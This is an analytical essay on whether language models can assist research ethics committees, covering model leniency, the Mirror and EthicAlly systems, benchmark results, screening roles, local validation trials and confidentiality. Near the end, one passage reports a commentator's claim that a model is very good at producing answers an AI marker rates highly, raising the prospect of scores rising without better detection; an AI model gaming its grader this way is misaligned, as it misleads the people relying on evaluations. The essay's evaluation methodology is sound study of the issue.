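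Telling the judges to use extreme scores increased the spread of their ratings (the standard deviation) by only 0.33 points on a nine-point scale. Comparing two hypotheses directly worked slightly better, but the models chose the more novel one in only 53% to 61% of pairs, and their preferences changed when the researchers asked a logically equivalent question.

Two of the judges also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI-generated hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the scientists' 6.20, while Gemini gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Bao and colleagues found no support for this difference in the experts' ratings. Nobody has tested whether a model would also overrate a protocol drafted by another model, but it would be worth testing because investigators already use chatbots to write their applications.

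### Would a model be too lenient with protocols?

These results do not firmly establish that a chatbot would approve dangerous trials.

A selective conference should reject a dull paper even if it harms nobody, but an ethics committee should approve a dull study if it is sound and harmless. An exciting trial with unacceptable risks may deserve a place at the conference but not the committee's approval. Poor judgement of which papers are interesting is therefore not much evidence of poor judgement about risk. GPT-4o-mini's kappa of 0.112 shouldn't be used to predict how well a model would agree with an ethics committee, especially if the model is one of the far stronger ones of late 2026.

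A protocol must meet every applicable condition for approval, so a tester can also ask a model about each condition separately and withhold approval if the protocol fails any of them. The conference ratings and hypothesis scores had no such rule. An overall score lets good features make up for bad ones, but an ethics committee isn't supposed to let a study's strengths make up for, say, an inadequate consent process. Deciding condition by condition might make a model stricter, although nobody seems to have checked.

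The tendency to rate almost everything in the upper middle of a scale is more likely to carry over, because it doesn't seem to depend much on the subject. It appeared with machine-learning papers and with hypotheses in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and in several models from different companies.

The audit of medical dilemmas appears to point the other way, since its models answered "no" more often than "yes". The difference may be that a dilemma presents the problem, while a paper or hypothesis leaves the judge to find the fault. A model that misses a fault has no reason to give a low score. If so, a general-purpose model reading a full protocol would behave more like the paper reviewers than the models in the audit, suggesting some improvements and recommending approval. This is a guess, but it fits the case of the girl with the broken elbow, where Gemini answered "yes"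 until the question mentioned consent.

Leniency would be hard to detect in ethics review. At the conference, a model that accepted everything matched the reviewers on only about 40% of papers, so the failure was obvious. Ethics committees usually ask for changes, so a model that always recommended approval with changes would seem to agree with them well. If someone publishes a direct comparison that reports 80% agreement, the first thing to check is what the model recommended for the studies that the committee refused or deferred.

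### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose a committee defers the diabetes trial because patients must stop taking their tablets, and a model recommends approval with changes. The mismatch alone isn't enough to tell whether the model made a mistake, or what the mistake was.

A tester should first use one extra run to check whether the model missed the problem. The tester gives the model the committee's list of problems, without the verdict, and asks only for a decision. If the model now defers the trial, it approved the trial earlier because it missed the problem. If it still approves, there are three explanations to distinguish.

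The model may be lenient, identifying the risk of stopping the tablets but rating it as minor, as it does with nearly every risk in every protocol. Or it may give more weight than the committee does to a clean scientific answer and less to twelve weeks of poor blood sugar control. Or the committee may know something that isn't in the documents. Perhaps nobody answers the clinic's telephone at weekends, so patients whose blood sugar rose on a Friday night would get no help until Monday.

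These explanations predict different results across a set of protocols.

| Test | Leniency | Different weighing of values | Missing local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the direction of the mismatches | Nearly all are approvals of studies that the committee held up | They go both ways, depending on the values in conflict | They go both ways, and cluster by clinic or committee |
| Make the cut-off stricter, so that the model holds up as many studies as the committee | Agreement rises a lot | Agreement changes little | Agreement changes little |
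| Give the model the local facts | Agreement changes little | Agreement changes little | Agreement rises a lot |
| Show the same documents to members of a distant committee | They mostly side with the home committee | They side with the home committee or split | They often side with the model |

Committees approve far more studies than they refuse, so a reviewer who makes mistakes at random will usually seem too strict. If a committee approved 180 protocols and refused 20, a reviewer who made random mistakes on a tenth of each group would wrongly refuse 18 studies and wrongly approve two. If a model instead wrongly approves 14 studies and wrongly refuses none, leniency is a better explanation than chance, provided that the model had noticed the problems.

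The stricter cut-off is the test that Huang and Zhou ran on papers, and it would transfer easily to protocols. The tester asks the model to grade each protocol's worst unresolved problem from 1 to 10, ranks the protocols by that grade, and counts the worst 20 as refusals. This works only if the model spreads its grades out. GPT-4o-mini gave the same top score to 87 of the 232 papers, so its best 20 couldn't be identified, and a model that graded 90 protocols as "7" would cause the same problem. The method also requires knowing how many studies the committee refused. As Huang and Zhou point out about their own version, it can diagnose the problem, but nobody could use it on new submissions without estimating that number.

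Changing one thing at a time helps to test for different values. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) describes a suitable format, which it applies to clinical care. Physicians and models read hypothetical cases and choose between two recommendations, and the researchers label the cases with the values involved. For ethics review, the tester could write versions of the diabetes trial with two, four, eight, twelve and twenty-four weeks off the usual tablets, and record the number of weeks at which each reviewer stops approving it.

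If committee members stop at between six and ten weeks and the model at twenty, the model tolerates more temporary harm than they do. It may be more lenient in general, or it may have different priorities. To find out which, the tester needs to repeat the exercise with other conflicts, such as larger payments, less privacy or weaker consent. A lenient model will accept more than the members on every scale, while one with different priorities will accept more on some and less on others. For example, it might allow long periods without treatment but object to any use of medical records without consent.

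Disagreement among the members themselves also matters. Soffer and colleagues describe questions about teenagers seeking advice on sexual health in which the models uniformly chose strict confidentiality. Some of the physicians agreed, and others argued for exceptions where the patient or someone else was at risk. A committee that consulted a model siding with half of the experts would hear only one side of a real disagreement, and the same side each time.

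Local knowledge is the easiest of the three to supply, but it is also the easiest to test badly. If the tester adds only the sentence about the clinic's weekend telephone, the model will probably treat it as a hint, much as Gemini did with the word "consent". A fairer test adds the same file of facts about the clinic to every protocol, including those the committee approved. Most of the facts should be irrelevant to any particular study. If the model then defers the diabetes trial without objecting to the sound studies, it was missing information. If it starts to object to everything from that clinic, the file has only made it more likely to object.

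Members of a distant committee are a useful control because, like the model, they lack the home committee's local knowledge. Suppose five experienced reviewers from another region read the diabetes application and four would approve it with changes, as the model did. The home committee may still be right to defer the trial, since it knows about the weekends. But the model decided as most competent people would from those documents, and the remedy is to add the missing fact to the application, where human reviewers could use it too.

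## Whether newer models, better prompts or specialised training change the result

One sentence can supply a missing local fact, such as that nobody answers the clinic's telephone at weekends, but most failures are harder to fix. The usual suggestions are a newer model, a better prompt or special training in ethics review, and each helps with some failures but does little for others.

### Which remedy suits which failure

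A model's review can go wrong because the model lacks information about a rule or about the committee's own policies and past decisions, misses a problem, or weighs a problem differently than the committee does.

| Cause of the failure | Retrieval | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know a rule | Yes | Yes, if the user pastes the rule in | Yes, until the rule changes | Partly |
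| Does not know local policy or past decisions | Yes, if someone wrote them down | Yes, for a short policy | Partly | No |
| Does not notice a problem | Only a little | Yes, for problems someone has foreseen | Possibly | Probably |
| Weighs a problem differently | Partly, by supplying precedents | Partly, by stating thresholds | Yes, towards the committee it learned from | No clear reason to expect it |

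A model fine-tuned on the 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki may keep applying it after the 2024 revision until someone retrains it. If the model instead retrieves the rules from a stored file, someone only has to replace the file. A stronger model has usually learned more rules, but not those issued after its training ended.

Even a more capable model needs access to a committee's files to take account of local facts, such as a hospital's $300 cap on payments to participants or the committee's rejection of a similar trial last spring. Fine-tuning on those files may teach a model the committee's habits, but retrieving the relevant documents during a review can also show members the letter that a comment relies on.

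A model that misses a problem can often state the relevant rule. In the cases of the girl with the broken elbow and the dementia patients, Gemini and ChatGPT explained who had to consent only when the question mentioned consent. More training on the rules of consent would have taught them something they could already state. A fixed list of questions can help with problems that someone has foreseen. For problems no one has foreseen, a model that better connects distant parts of a document is probably the best hope. Retrieval helps little with these because it fetches only what a person or a model searches for.

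When a model and a committee weigh risks and benefits differently, the remedy depends on which of them is right. The committee could write in the prompt that it will not accept participants going more than eight weeks without treatment, or it could fine-tune a model on its decisions. Either would probably make the model agree with the committee more often, but the committee might be wrong.

### The proposal for a committee's own model

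The best-known case for specialised systems is *Chat-IRB?*, in which Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that off-the-shelf models sometimes lack the specialist knowledge and sense of context that ethics review needs. They propose that each committee could have a model adapted to its own work, but they did not build or test one. The summary of the January 2025 preprint, *Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review*, ends with a call for pilot studies.

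The committee would start with an existing model, perhaps an open one small enough to run on the hospital's own servers. It would fine-tune the model in two stages, first on laws, guidance on running trials and the literature on research ethics, and then on the institution's past applications, decision letters, minutes and policies. Retrieval would then give the model current documents. Before using it, staff would compare its output with past decisions. Afterwards, they would keep training it on the differences between its drafts and the committee's final decisions.

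Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect better accuracy and sensitivity to local conditions. They also expect a partial answer to the worry that a machine lacks empathy, since the records contain examples of human empathy and judgement.

The argument about local conditions is sound, at least for conditions recorded in the files. The argument about empathy is weak because a decision letter sets out what researchers should change but may leave out the discussion behind it. Grohmann also questions the assumption that everyone who reviews research has these qualities.

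The argument about accuracy depends on what the model learns from, and committee records are a questionable source of training data. The committees that Lidz and colleagues recorded often skipped the balance of risks and benefits, and a model trained on their minutes would learn to do the same. Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that the records may have blind spots, for example about groups that past research left out. Grohmann adds that a model trained by a committee biased against qualitative research would learn that bias.

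Their main safeguard is auditing, but part of the audit would compare the model with the same committee. Suppose the committee overlooks the missing blood sugar risk in the diabetes trial's consent form and the model flags it. The system would record a difference between the draft and the final decision, and train the model to match the decision more closely. After enough of these corrections, the model would stop flagging the risk. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would also collect feedback from other groups and reviewers' reasons for departing from the model's advice, which might reveal some of these cases. Having someone outside the committee judge each disagreement before it was used for training would be safer.

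Over-reliance could make this worse. Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry that members will defer to a model that seems authoritative. If they do, the committee's decisions will move towards the model's drafts, and the agreement measured in the audit will rise even if the drafts are poor.

Examples are also scarce. A model trained on the Israeli military committee's three years of records would have only 19 refusals to learn from. General literature can partly make up for this, but it can't show how that committee decides which protocols to refuse.

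Even a successful system might make each committee's decisions more consistent without reducing disagreement between committees. Porsdam Mann and colleagues make this point about social and behavioural research, where risks are often subjective, and it seems likely to apply to medicine too. If each of the three English committees that disagreed over 18 applications had trained a model on its own letters, the models would probably have disagreed as well.

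### A specialised system tested on real applications

In February 2026, Ding and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai described Mirror, a specialised system they had built. The team included a member of the ethics committee at the university's Zhongshan Hospital. Mirror is based on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

Mirror fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 41,218 questions with worked reasoning and answers, drawn from 22,424 books, papers, regulations and expert statements. Another language model, Doubao, wrote the questions and most of the reasoning. More than half of the questions came from books, and about 10% came from regulations and guidelines. Because the training set contained no real committee records, Mirror tests the first stage of the Chat-IRB proposal, training on general material, but does not test whether training on an institution's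 own decisions helps.

The first test had 8,498 questions in two sets, one on general research ethics and one on interpreting regulations. Some models answered directly, and others reasoned first.

| Correct answers | General research ethics | Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| **Answering directly** | | |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 65.4% | 54.0% |
| Mirror | 76.1% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, unmodified | 73.8% | 64.7% |
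| GPT-4.1, unmodified | 73.2% | 62.2% |
| **Reasoning first** | | |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 63.6% | 56.7% |
| Mirror | 69.3% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, unmodified | 73.8% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, unmodified | 83.2% | 82.1% |

Fine-tuning helped the small model Mirror overtake the much larger GPT-4.1. But DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model with no training in ethics review, beat Mirror's best scores by 7 points on general ethics and 16 on regulations. Mirror even had an advantage on the general questions, which came from the same collection as its training questions. Another language model, Doubao, marked the open-ended answers. For a committee that only wants a model that knows the rules, these results favour buying a stronger model over fine-tuning a small one.

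The other test is more important because it used 100 real applications, with identifying details removed. Experts had marked which rules each application broke. Ding and colleagues first gave the applications to unmodified models without further guidance, then ran the same models inside Mirror's software.

That software turns regulations into short rules with four parts: a condition, the person responsible, a word such as "must", and an action. For example, if the participants are children, the investigator must obtain a guardian's consent. The software selects every rule that applies to the type of study and the people involved. For each rule, it fetches the five most relevant passages from the application and has the model judge whether the application complies.

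| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| **Application only** | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 12% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 33% |
| **With Mirror's rules and passages** | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 55% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46% | 85% |
| Mirror's fine-tuned model | 94% | 76% |

Used alone, the general-purpose models missed more than four in five of the violations. They did not have the rules, and the answer key listed only rule violations, so a sensible objection that matched no rule would have earned no credit. The scores are therefore a harsh measure of how well the models spot ethical problems, but they do show the risk of pasting in an application and asking whether it complies with the regulations.

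Supplying the rules and passages raised GPT-4.1's recall from 15% to 63% without changing the model. This is the paper's most useful result for a committee that can't train its own model. The software prompts the model with one narrow question at a time, so it works only for problems that a rule covers. It would probably have trouble with the $600 payment in the diabetes trial, because a search for the promise about leaving without penalty may not retrieve the payment rule.

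Fine-tuning then took the same small model from 55% to 94%, with the same rules and passages. Better knowledge of ethics probably doesn't explain all of this gain, since Mirror beat GPT-4.1 by only three or four points on the examination but by 31 points here. Mirror may have become more likely to call something a violation, but that can't explain all of the gain either, because its precision was also higher than GPT-4.1's. Whatever its cause, the large gain counts in favour of specialised training.

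The evidence for fine-tuning's advantage has several limitations. Ding and colleagues didn't run DeepSeek-R1, which scored highest on the examination, on the applications, where every model had to answer without reasoning first. We therefore don't know whether fine-tuning would still have an advantage over a strong reasoning model given the same rules. They don't report the number of violations in the answer key, but four of the seven recall figures match a total of 72, with Mirror finding 68. If that is the total, the 95% confidence interval for Mirror's recall runs from about 86% to 98%. The applications were mostly standard life-science studies, and Ding and colleagues say the set doesn't cover the full range of review, such as high-risk clinical trials. The same team also built the rules, the model and the test.

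Experts also rated how professional the reports were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the rules, GPT-4.1 scored 0.41 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.20, although GPT-4.1 had found fewer violations. With the rules, GPT-4.1's recall quadrupled but its score barely changed (0.40), so a committee can't judge such a report by how well it reads.

For harder proposals, Mirror runs a mock committee. Model-based agents raise concerns in the roles of an ethicist, a doctor, a lawyer, a lay representative and others. Another agent responds as the investigator, and a secretary writes up what remains unresolved. Ding and colleagues tried this on ten invented proposals and describe two of them. In a study of families with a hereditary disease, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 raised concerns about consent, privacy and data security. Only Mirror identified the risk that genetic tests might reveal that a child was not related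 to one of its parents. In a trial of a traditional herbal formula, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 identified no major concerns, but Mirror flagged the need for evidence that each ingredient was safe for these patients.

Both objections are specific and good, and a simple checklist might miss them. But they come from two examples chosen out of ten, with no scores given. Mirror's mock committee also included a genetics specialist for the family study and a traditional medicine specialist for the herbal trial, and assigning those roles hints at where to look. The paper describes the other models as single reviewers in one place and as having the same committee set-up in another. It is therefore unclear whether the difference came from the training or from the roles, which anyone can assign in a prompt.

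### A long prompt without special training

EthicAlly, Grohmann's tool for social scientists, relies on a prompt alone. Grohmann, who heads the ethics committee of the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, an Austrian research organisation, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write the first version of the prompt, reasoning that the model might be best at identifying what information it needed. This idea remains untested because nobody compared the result with a prompt written by a person.

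The user enters a proposal, a discipline and a country. Within about a minute, the tool returns a report with a list of problems, suggested remedies and a risk score from 1 to 5.

Grohmann tested the instructions on 25 fictional proposals, each with an ethical flaw. ChatGPT-4o wrote them, with instructions to hide the serious breaches as if someone were trying to deceive a committee. Claude found the intended flaw in 24. The exception was a scheme to encourage homeless people into work, which Claude first saw as harmless but Grohmann saw as an attempt to impose social norms on them. Grohmann accepts that many human reviewers would have agreed with Claude. The disagreement seems to be about how much weight to give the concern over social norms, and a better prompt would resolve it only by including Grohmann's view.

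One of the 25 closely resembles a problem in the diabetes trial. A surgeon planned to interview patients on his own ward. They would receive a full information sheet and an assurance that refusing would not affect their care, so the consent procedure would have passed a checklist. The model flagged the patients' dependence on the surgeon and recommended that someone not involved in their care recruit and interview them. It gave the study the worst possible risk score, 5, although this one change would fix most of the problem. So a general-purpose model with a detailed prompt can be severe as well as lenient.

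A result of 24 out of 25 is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 18%, and this estimate applies only to short proposals written by another model. Every proposal had an intended flaw, so the test could not show how often the tool wrongly flags a sound study. The tool also declines to review clinical research, which Grohmann attributes mainly to the legal risk of giving such advice in Austria without the right qualifications.

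Grohmann compares the result with the seven-case test from Bahrain, in which models missed important points until Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan asked follow-up questions. The Bahrain prompt told each model to assume that it was a committee member, but didn't specify the country or the relevant rules. Grohmann attributes the difference in performance to newer technology and better design. Both probably helped, but the cases, the subject and the marking also changed. Testing both prompts on the old and new models would have separated the effects of the prompt and the model.

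Evidence from another kind of review suggests that prompts can have large but unpredictable effects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research (research on preventing harm from AI systems) an experienced researcher would prefer. Guessing would be right half the time. Giving the models the scoring guide the experienced researchers had used raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Fable 5 from 46% to 60%.

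Baig and colleagues also added examples of past human judgements to the prompt, similar to how the Chat-IRB proposal would use old decisions. With the guide already in the prompt, the examples raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 48% to 54% and lowered that of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations showed that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. A committee that supplies its old letters could likewise get a model that imitates its members' preferences without judging the study any better. Fine-tuning on thousands of letters might work differently from putting a few examples in a prompt, but the danger is similar.

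### Whether newer models judge better

Most published tests on protocols and consent forms used models from 2023 and 2024, and there are good reasons to expect current models to do better. The early-2023 ChatGPT could take in only a few thousand words at a time, too few for a full application, whereas later models can take in the whole set of documents. Later models are also better at working through several steps, as they must to connect a payment rule on one page with a promise on another.

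In Mirror's examination, larger unmodified Qwen3 models scored higher on general ethics when answering directly, with scores of 65%, 67% and 74% from smallest to largest. Having the models reason before answering raised all three models' scores on regulations by two to three points but didn't improve their scores on general ethics. Reasoning may help more with applying a rule than with questions of principle, although the gains are small and come from one family of models.

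Models have also become much better at designing research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them plan experiments, see the results and plan again. Human experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same level (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). On this measure, the leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Measured by final scores, progress was slower, with a doubling time of nearly 15 months and no recent acceleration.

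This matters for ethics review because some ethical objections are about trial design. In the diabetes trial, one reviewer asked why the clinic could not give the new drug on top of the usual tablets. A model that is good at designing trials should be more likely to think of that alternative.

Models seem to improve less reliably at judging which research is worth doing. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

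TASTE supports the same conclusion. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with 60%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the newest models and did very well on general tests, but they scored near chance on this one.

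With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't rank the models. It does show that a newer, generally stronger model need not be noticeably better at this kind of judgement. The human standard was also shaky, since researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and filtering. The 77% therefore applies to the clearer cases.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a proper chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the model wrote little and could not search the web. The objection is fair, and Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer. But the other models that Baig and colleagues tested did not improve consistently with more reasoning.

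Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody had tested for. Some of the failures occurred because the models gave too much weight to how well the proposal answered it, despite an instruction in the scoring guide not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same one. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. An ethics committee can't easily leave out a study's purpose, because it needs that information to judge whether the risks are reasonable.

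Feedback may explain the contrast with TasteVal. A model that plans a poor experiment gets a poor result and can try something else, but a model gets no such feedback when it compares two proposals or reviews a protocol before the study has begun. If this is right, newer models should improve faster at suggesting safer designs than at deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though nobody has tested this on medical protocols.

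General ability also doesn't fully carry over to ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but poor at working out what the user wants, and as very good at producing what an AI marker will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but it matters for tests of new models on ethics review. If another model marks the answers, as one did for Ding and colleagues' open-ended questions, a new release could score higher by giving answers the marker rates highly, without finding more of the problems.

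## What a committee can hand to a model and how to check it first

How good a model has to be depends on what the committee does with its output. A committee could use a model to screen submissions and decide which ones members read, to act as a second reader after the members, or to give the verdict. A model that is too weak for screening may still be useful as a second reader.

### One model in three roles

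Suppose a committee receives 100 protocols, of which 20 have a serious defect. The members read all 100 and miss 3 of the 20. A model finds 18 of the 20 (90%) and wrongly flags 24 of the 80 sound protocols (30%).

| | Members alone | Members read only what the model flags | Members read everything, then the model does | Model decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols that members read | 100 | 42 | 100 | 0 |
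| Defective protocols that get through, if errors are independent | 3 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Defective protocols that get through, if errors coincide | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sound protocols that the model wrongly flags | 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

When the model screens first, it misses 2 of the 20 defective protocols, and the committee members never read them. At their usual rate of 3 misses in 20, the members miss an average of 2.7 of the other 18, which brings the total to 4.7. If the model's 2 misses are among the 3 that the members would have missed anyway, the total stays at 3.

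When the model is a second reader, a defect gets through only if both the members and the model miss it. If their errors are independent, the model catches 90% of the members' 3 misses, leaving 0.3 on average. If the errors coincide, the members also miss the 2 protocols that the model misses, so 2 get through. Independent errors therefore make a model more useful as a second reader but more dangerous as a screener.

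### Screening before the members read

A screener's worst error is to miss a defective protocol, because nobody reads that protocol again. Spot checks would reveal few of these misses. If the members read a random tenth of the 58 unflagged protocols, they would find a defective one about once in every 500 submissions.

The 90% in the example is also higher than the rate in Ding and colleagues' test on real applications, where GPT-4.1 found 63% of rule violations, and only when their software supplied the rules. A screener that found 63% of the defective protocols would leave about 7 of the 20 unread. The number might be lower, since a protocol with several violations is easier to flag than one with only one. Still, a committee should let a model decide what its members read only if it has strong evidence, from protocols like its own, that the model almost never misses a serious defect.

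Screening for completeness is much safer, because the members still read every protocol. If the model overlooks a missing questionnaire, a member will probably notice later, after some delay. A false alarm that sends back a complete application is more annoying. The *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026) requires committees to give a first outcome within 30 days of receiving a valid application, so a false alarm makes those 30 days start later. Staff can prevent this by looking for each document the model flags as missing.

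Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, interviewed Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic, director of regulatory affairs at the Feinstein Institutes for Medical Research. He recommends AI for this kind of intake work, including sorting submissions by type of review, but not on its own, and he considers it unreliable for a comprehensive ethical review. Sorting is risky because if a model wrongly labels a study exempt, no committee reviews it, so the error has the same effect as a screener's miss. People make this mistake too, as with the ten studies wrongly exempted at American veterans' hospitals.

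Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, uses a safer arrangement for assessing clinical trials, in which AI flags potential issues for human assessors to examine, according to Digital Health's *AI is helping to speed clinical trial approval times, says MHRA* (2025). The time to approve a trial has fallen by more than half, but this followed reforms in 2023 and new digital platforms, so it is poor evidence of what the AI contributed.

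### Reading after the members

Using the model as a second reader cannot keep a protocol from being read, because the members have already read them all. The main drawback is the time they spend on false alarms. In every 100 protocols, if the model's errors are independent of the members', it flags 2.7 of the 3 protocols that the members missed, along with 24 sound ones, so about one new alarm in ten is real. If the errors coincide, one in 25 is real. At ten minutes per alarm, the members would spend a little over four hours on these checks, which seems worthwhile for catching between one and three serious defects.

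This assumes the model raises one alarm per protocol, and only over something serious. The models in Hey and colleagues' test listed six to nine issues in every report. At eight per protocol, the members would have 800 comments to read, and they would probably stop reading them carefully long before the end. The prompt should therefore ask only for problems that would hold up approval.

To justify using a model as a second reader, a committee needs to know how many of the defects its members missed the model catches, and how much time the false alarms take. Overall recall is the wrong measure because it also counts defects the members had already found. Suppose there are 20 defects and the members find 17. A model that finds the same 17 and 1 of the other 3 has a recall of 90%, and so does a model that finds 15 of the 17 and all 3 of the others. Combined with the members' review, the first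 model leaves 2 defects undetected and the second leaves none.

Even a mediocre model could be worth having. If it caught 63% of problems and its errors were independent of the members', it would cut the number of problems missed from 3 to about 1. But the errors may well coincide, since the models in the Bahrain test and the committees that Lidz and colleagues recorded were both weak on risk.

### Giving the verdict

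There are two reasons not to let the model decide, even though it misses fewer defective protocols than the members do in the example. First, it would hold up 24 of the sound studies, nearly a third of them, though a better model might not. The second reason is more basic: the 90% measures only whether the model notices a defect, not whether it can decide what to do about it.

The worst error a model can make in this role is approving a dangerous study, and evidence about that error is the hardest to collect. At the Israeli military committee's refusal rate, a tester would need about 1,000 protocols to get 59 refused ones.

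If many committees used the same model, it would also repeat its mistakes in all of them. The twelve British committees that split over opt-out consent would probably have all given the same answer if they had relied on one model. That agreement would be an improvement only if the answer was right, because no committee would be left to object to a wrong one.

Present rules do not allow a committee to hand its decision to a model. In the United States, only members can vote. In Britain, the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* requires at least five members to attend, including the chair and a lay member. A committee can delegate some of its work, but only to its chairs, its staff and sub-committees of its members. It can also consult specialist referees, who advise on the questions put to them but do not count towards the quorum or take part in the decision. That role seems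 about right for a model too.

A model could assist with some of the delegated work. In Britain, staff may check the evidence an applicant sends in reply to the full committee's provisional opinion. A model could set each of the committee's requests beside the applicant's answer and mark any that remain unanswered, and a staff member would then confirm the result.

### Running a local trial

Published results come from other models, countries and kinds of study, so a committee should test a model on the committee's own files before using it.

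To check a model, the committee starts by choosing past protocols. They should be recent enough to fall under the current rules, and the committee should use the versions researchers first submitted, before its comments improved them. The simplest fair choice is every protocol from a fixed period. If that yields too few serious defects, the committee can add more defective protocols from earlier years or plant defects in sound ones, as long as it reports the results for these separately. It should leave out protocols researchers have since published, because they may be in the model's training data.

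Next, someone outside the test removes every trace of the committee's decision. This includes the committee's letter and any other hints, such as a cover note in which the researchers thank the committee for its comments on the placebo, a file name ending in "revised after review", or tracked changes that show which sentence in a consent form the committee disliked.

The committee then fixes the prompt, the model version and the scoring rules in writing before the first run. It can try out prompts on a separate set of protocols but not on the test set, because a prompt tuned on the test set may work only on those cases. This could have happened with the 44 cases used by Mugu and colleagues. The rules should define a serious defect, state how specific a comment must be to count as finding one, and set the number of misses at which the model fails. If the committee plans to run the model once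 per protocol in ordinary use, it should score a single run per protocol in the trial.

Members judge the results blind. Two or more who did not originally review these protocols first read each one and list its problems without seeing the model's output. An assistant then mixes their objections with the model's and those in the original letter, and rewrites them all in the same plain style so that nobody can recognise a chatbot's phrasing. The members decide which objections are valid and how serious each one is, so the model gets credit for real problems that the committee overlooked. A small committee may struggle to find members who don't remember the cases. In Britain, it should be able to borrow a few from a neighbouring committee, because members can already attend other committees' meetings as co-opted members.

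Finally, the committee counts the misses by severity, because failing to notice that a protocol has no stopping rule is more serious than failing to notice five undefined acronyms.

The trial needs at least 59 defective protocols. If the model misses none of them, the small-sample formula given earlier puts its miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence (0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.9%).

The model in the example, which misses one defect in ten, would pass this test about once in 500 attempts. Even a model that misses 1% of defects would pass only 55% of the time. A committee can reject fewer good models by deciding in advance to allow one miss, but it then needs 93 defective protocols to support the same conclusion. The model that misses 1% of defects would pass that version about 76% of the time.

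If a fifth of submissions have a serious defect, a committee would need about 295 protocols to find 59 defective ones. A committee that reviews 60 a year would need five years of files, and the older ones would fall under older rules. Committees would do better to pool their cases. British committees gave 3,990 studies a final opinion in 2025, according to the HRA's *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026), so a national trial could collect enough defective protocols within months.

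The mix of defects also matters. If 50 of the 59 concern consent and only 9 concern physical risk, a model that catches all 59 could still miss up to 28% of physical-risk defects in other protocols.

A committee that wants to use the model only as a second reader can begin with a smaller trial, since its members will still read everything. It could then run the model alongside live reviews for a few months and open the output only after each decision, so that the output doesn't affect the decisions. This would show how often the model catches something that the members missed in ordinary work. The result holds only for the version tested, so the committee should repeat at least part of the trial when the supplier replaces the model.

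### Confidentiality

Even the trial requires the committee to put researchers' unpublished plans into a model. British members must keep applications and deliberations confidential. Observers at a meeting must sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive only the agenda and joining details, not the application papers. A member who pastes a protocol into a personal chatbot account gives an outside company a document that the committee would not give an observer.

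Removing names from a protocol is only a partial solution, because the confidential part is often the design itself, such as a drug company's choice of dose or an academic's idea for a new trial. If an application includes information about individual patients, removing their names may not be enough to protect them either. Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb warn in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* that users or hackers may be able to re-identify people by combining research data with other data.

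Reviewing grant applications is a close parallel to reviewing protocols, and research funders have forbidden reviewers to give applications to AI tools. According to the Government of Canada's guidance, reviewers for Canada's federal funders may not upload an applicant's material to online AI tools, even to translate it, because this would breach the agreement they sign. National Health Executive's *Leading research funders agree to not use AI during peer-review process* reports that a group of British funders, including Cancer Research UK and Wellcome, agreed that their reviewers would not use generative AI.

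Some ethics committees already set a similar rule for applicants. In Canada, William Osler Health System's *Guidelines use of generative AI in submissions to Osler REB* forbid entering confidential information about participants, collaborators or institutions into generative AI systems. A committee with such a rule could hardly justify putting the finished application into a public chatbot.

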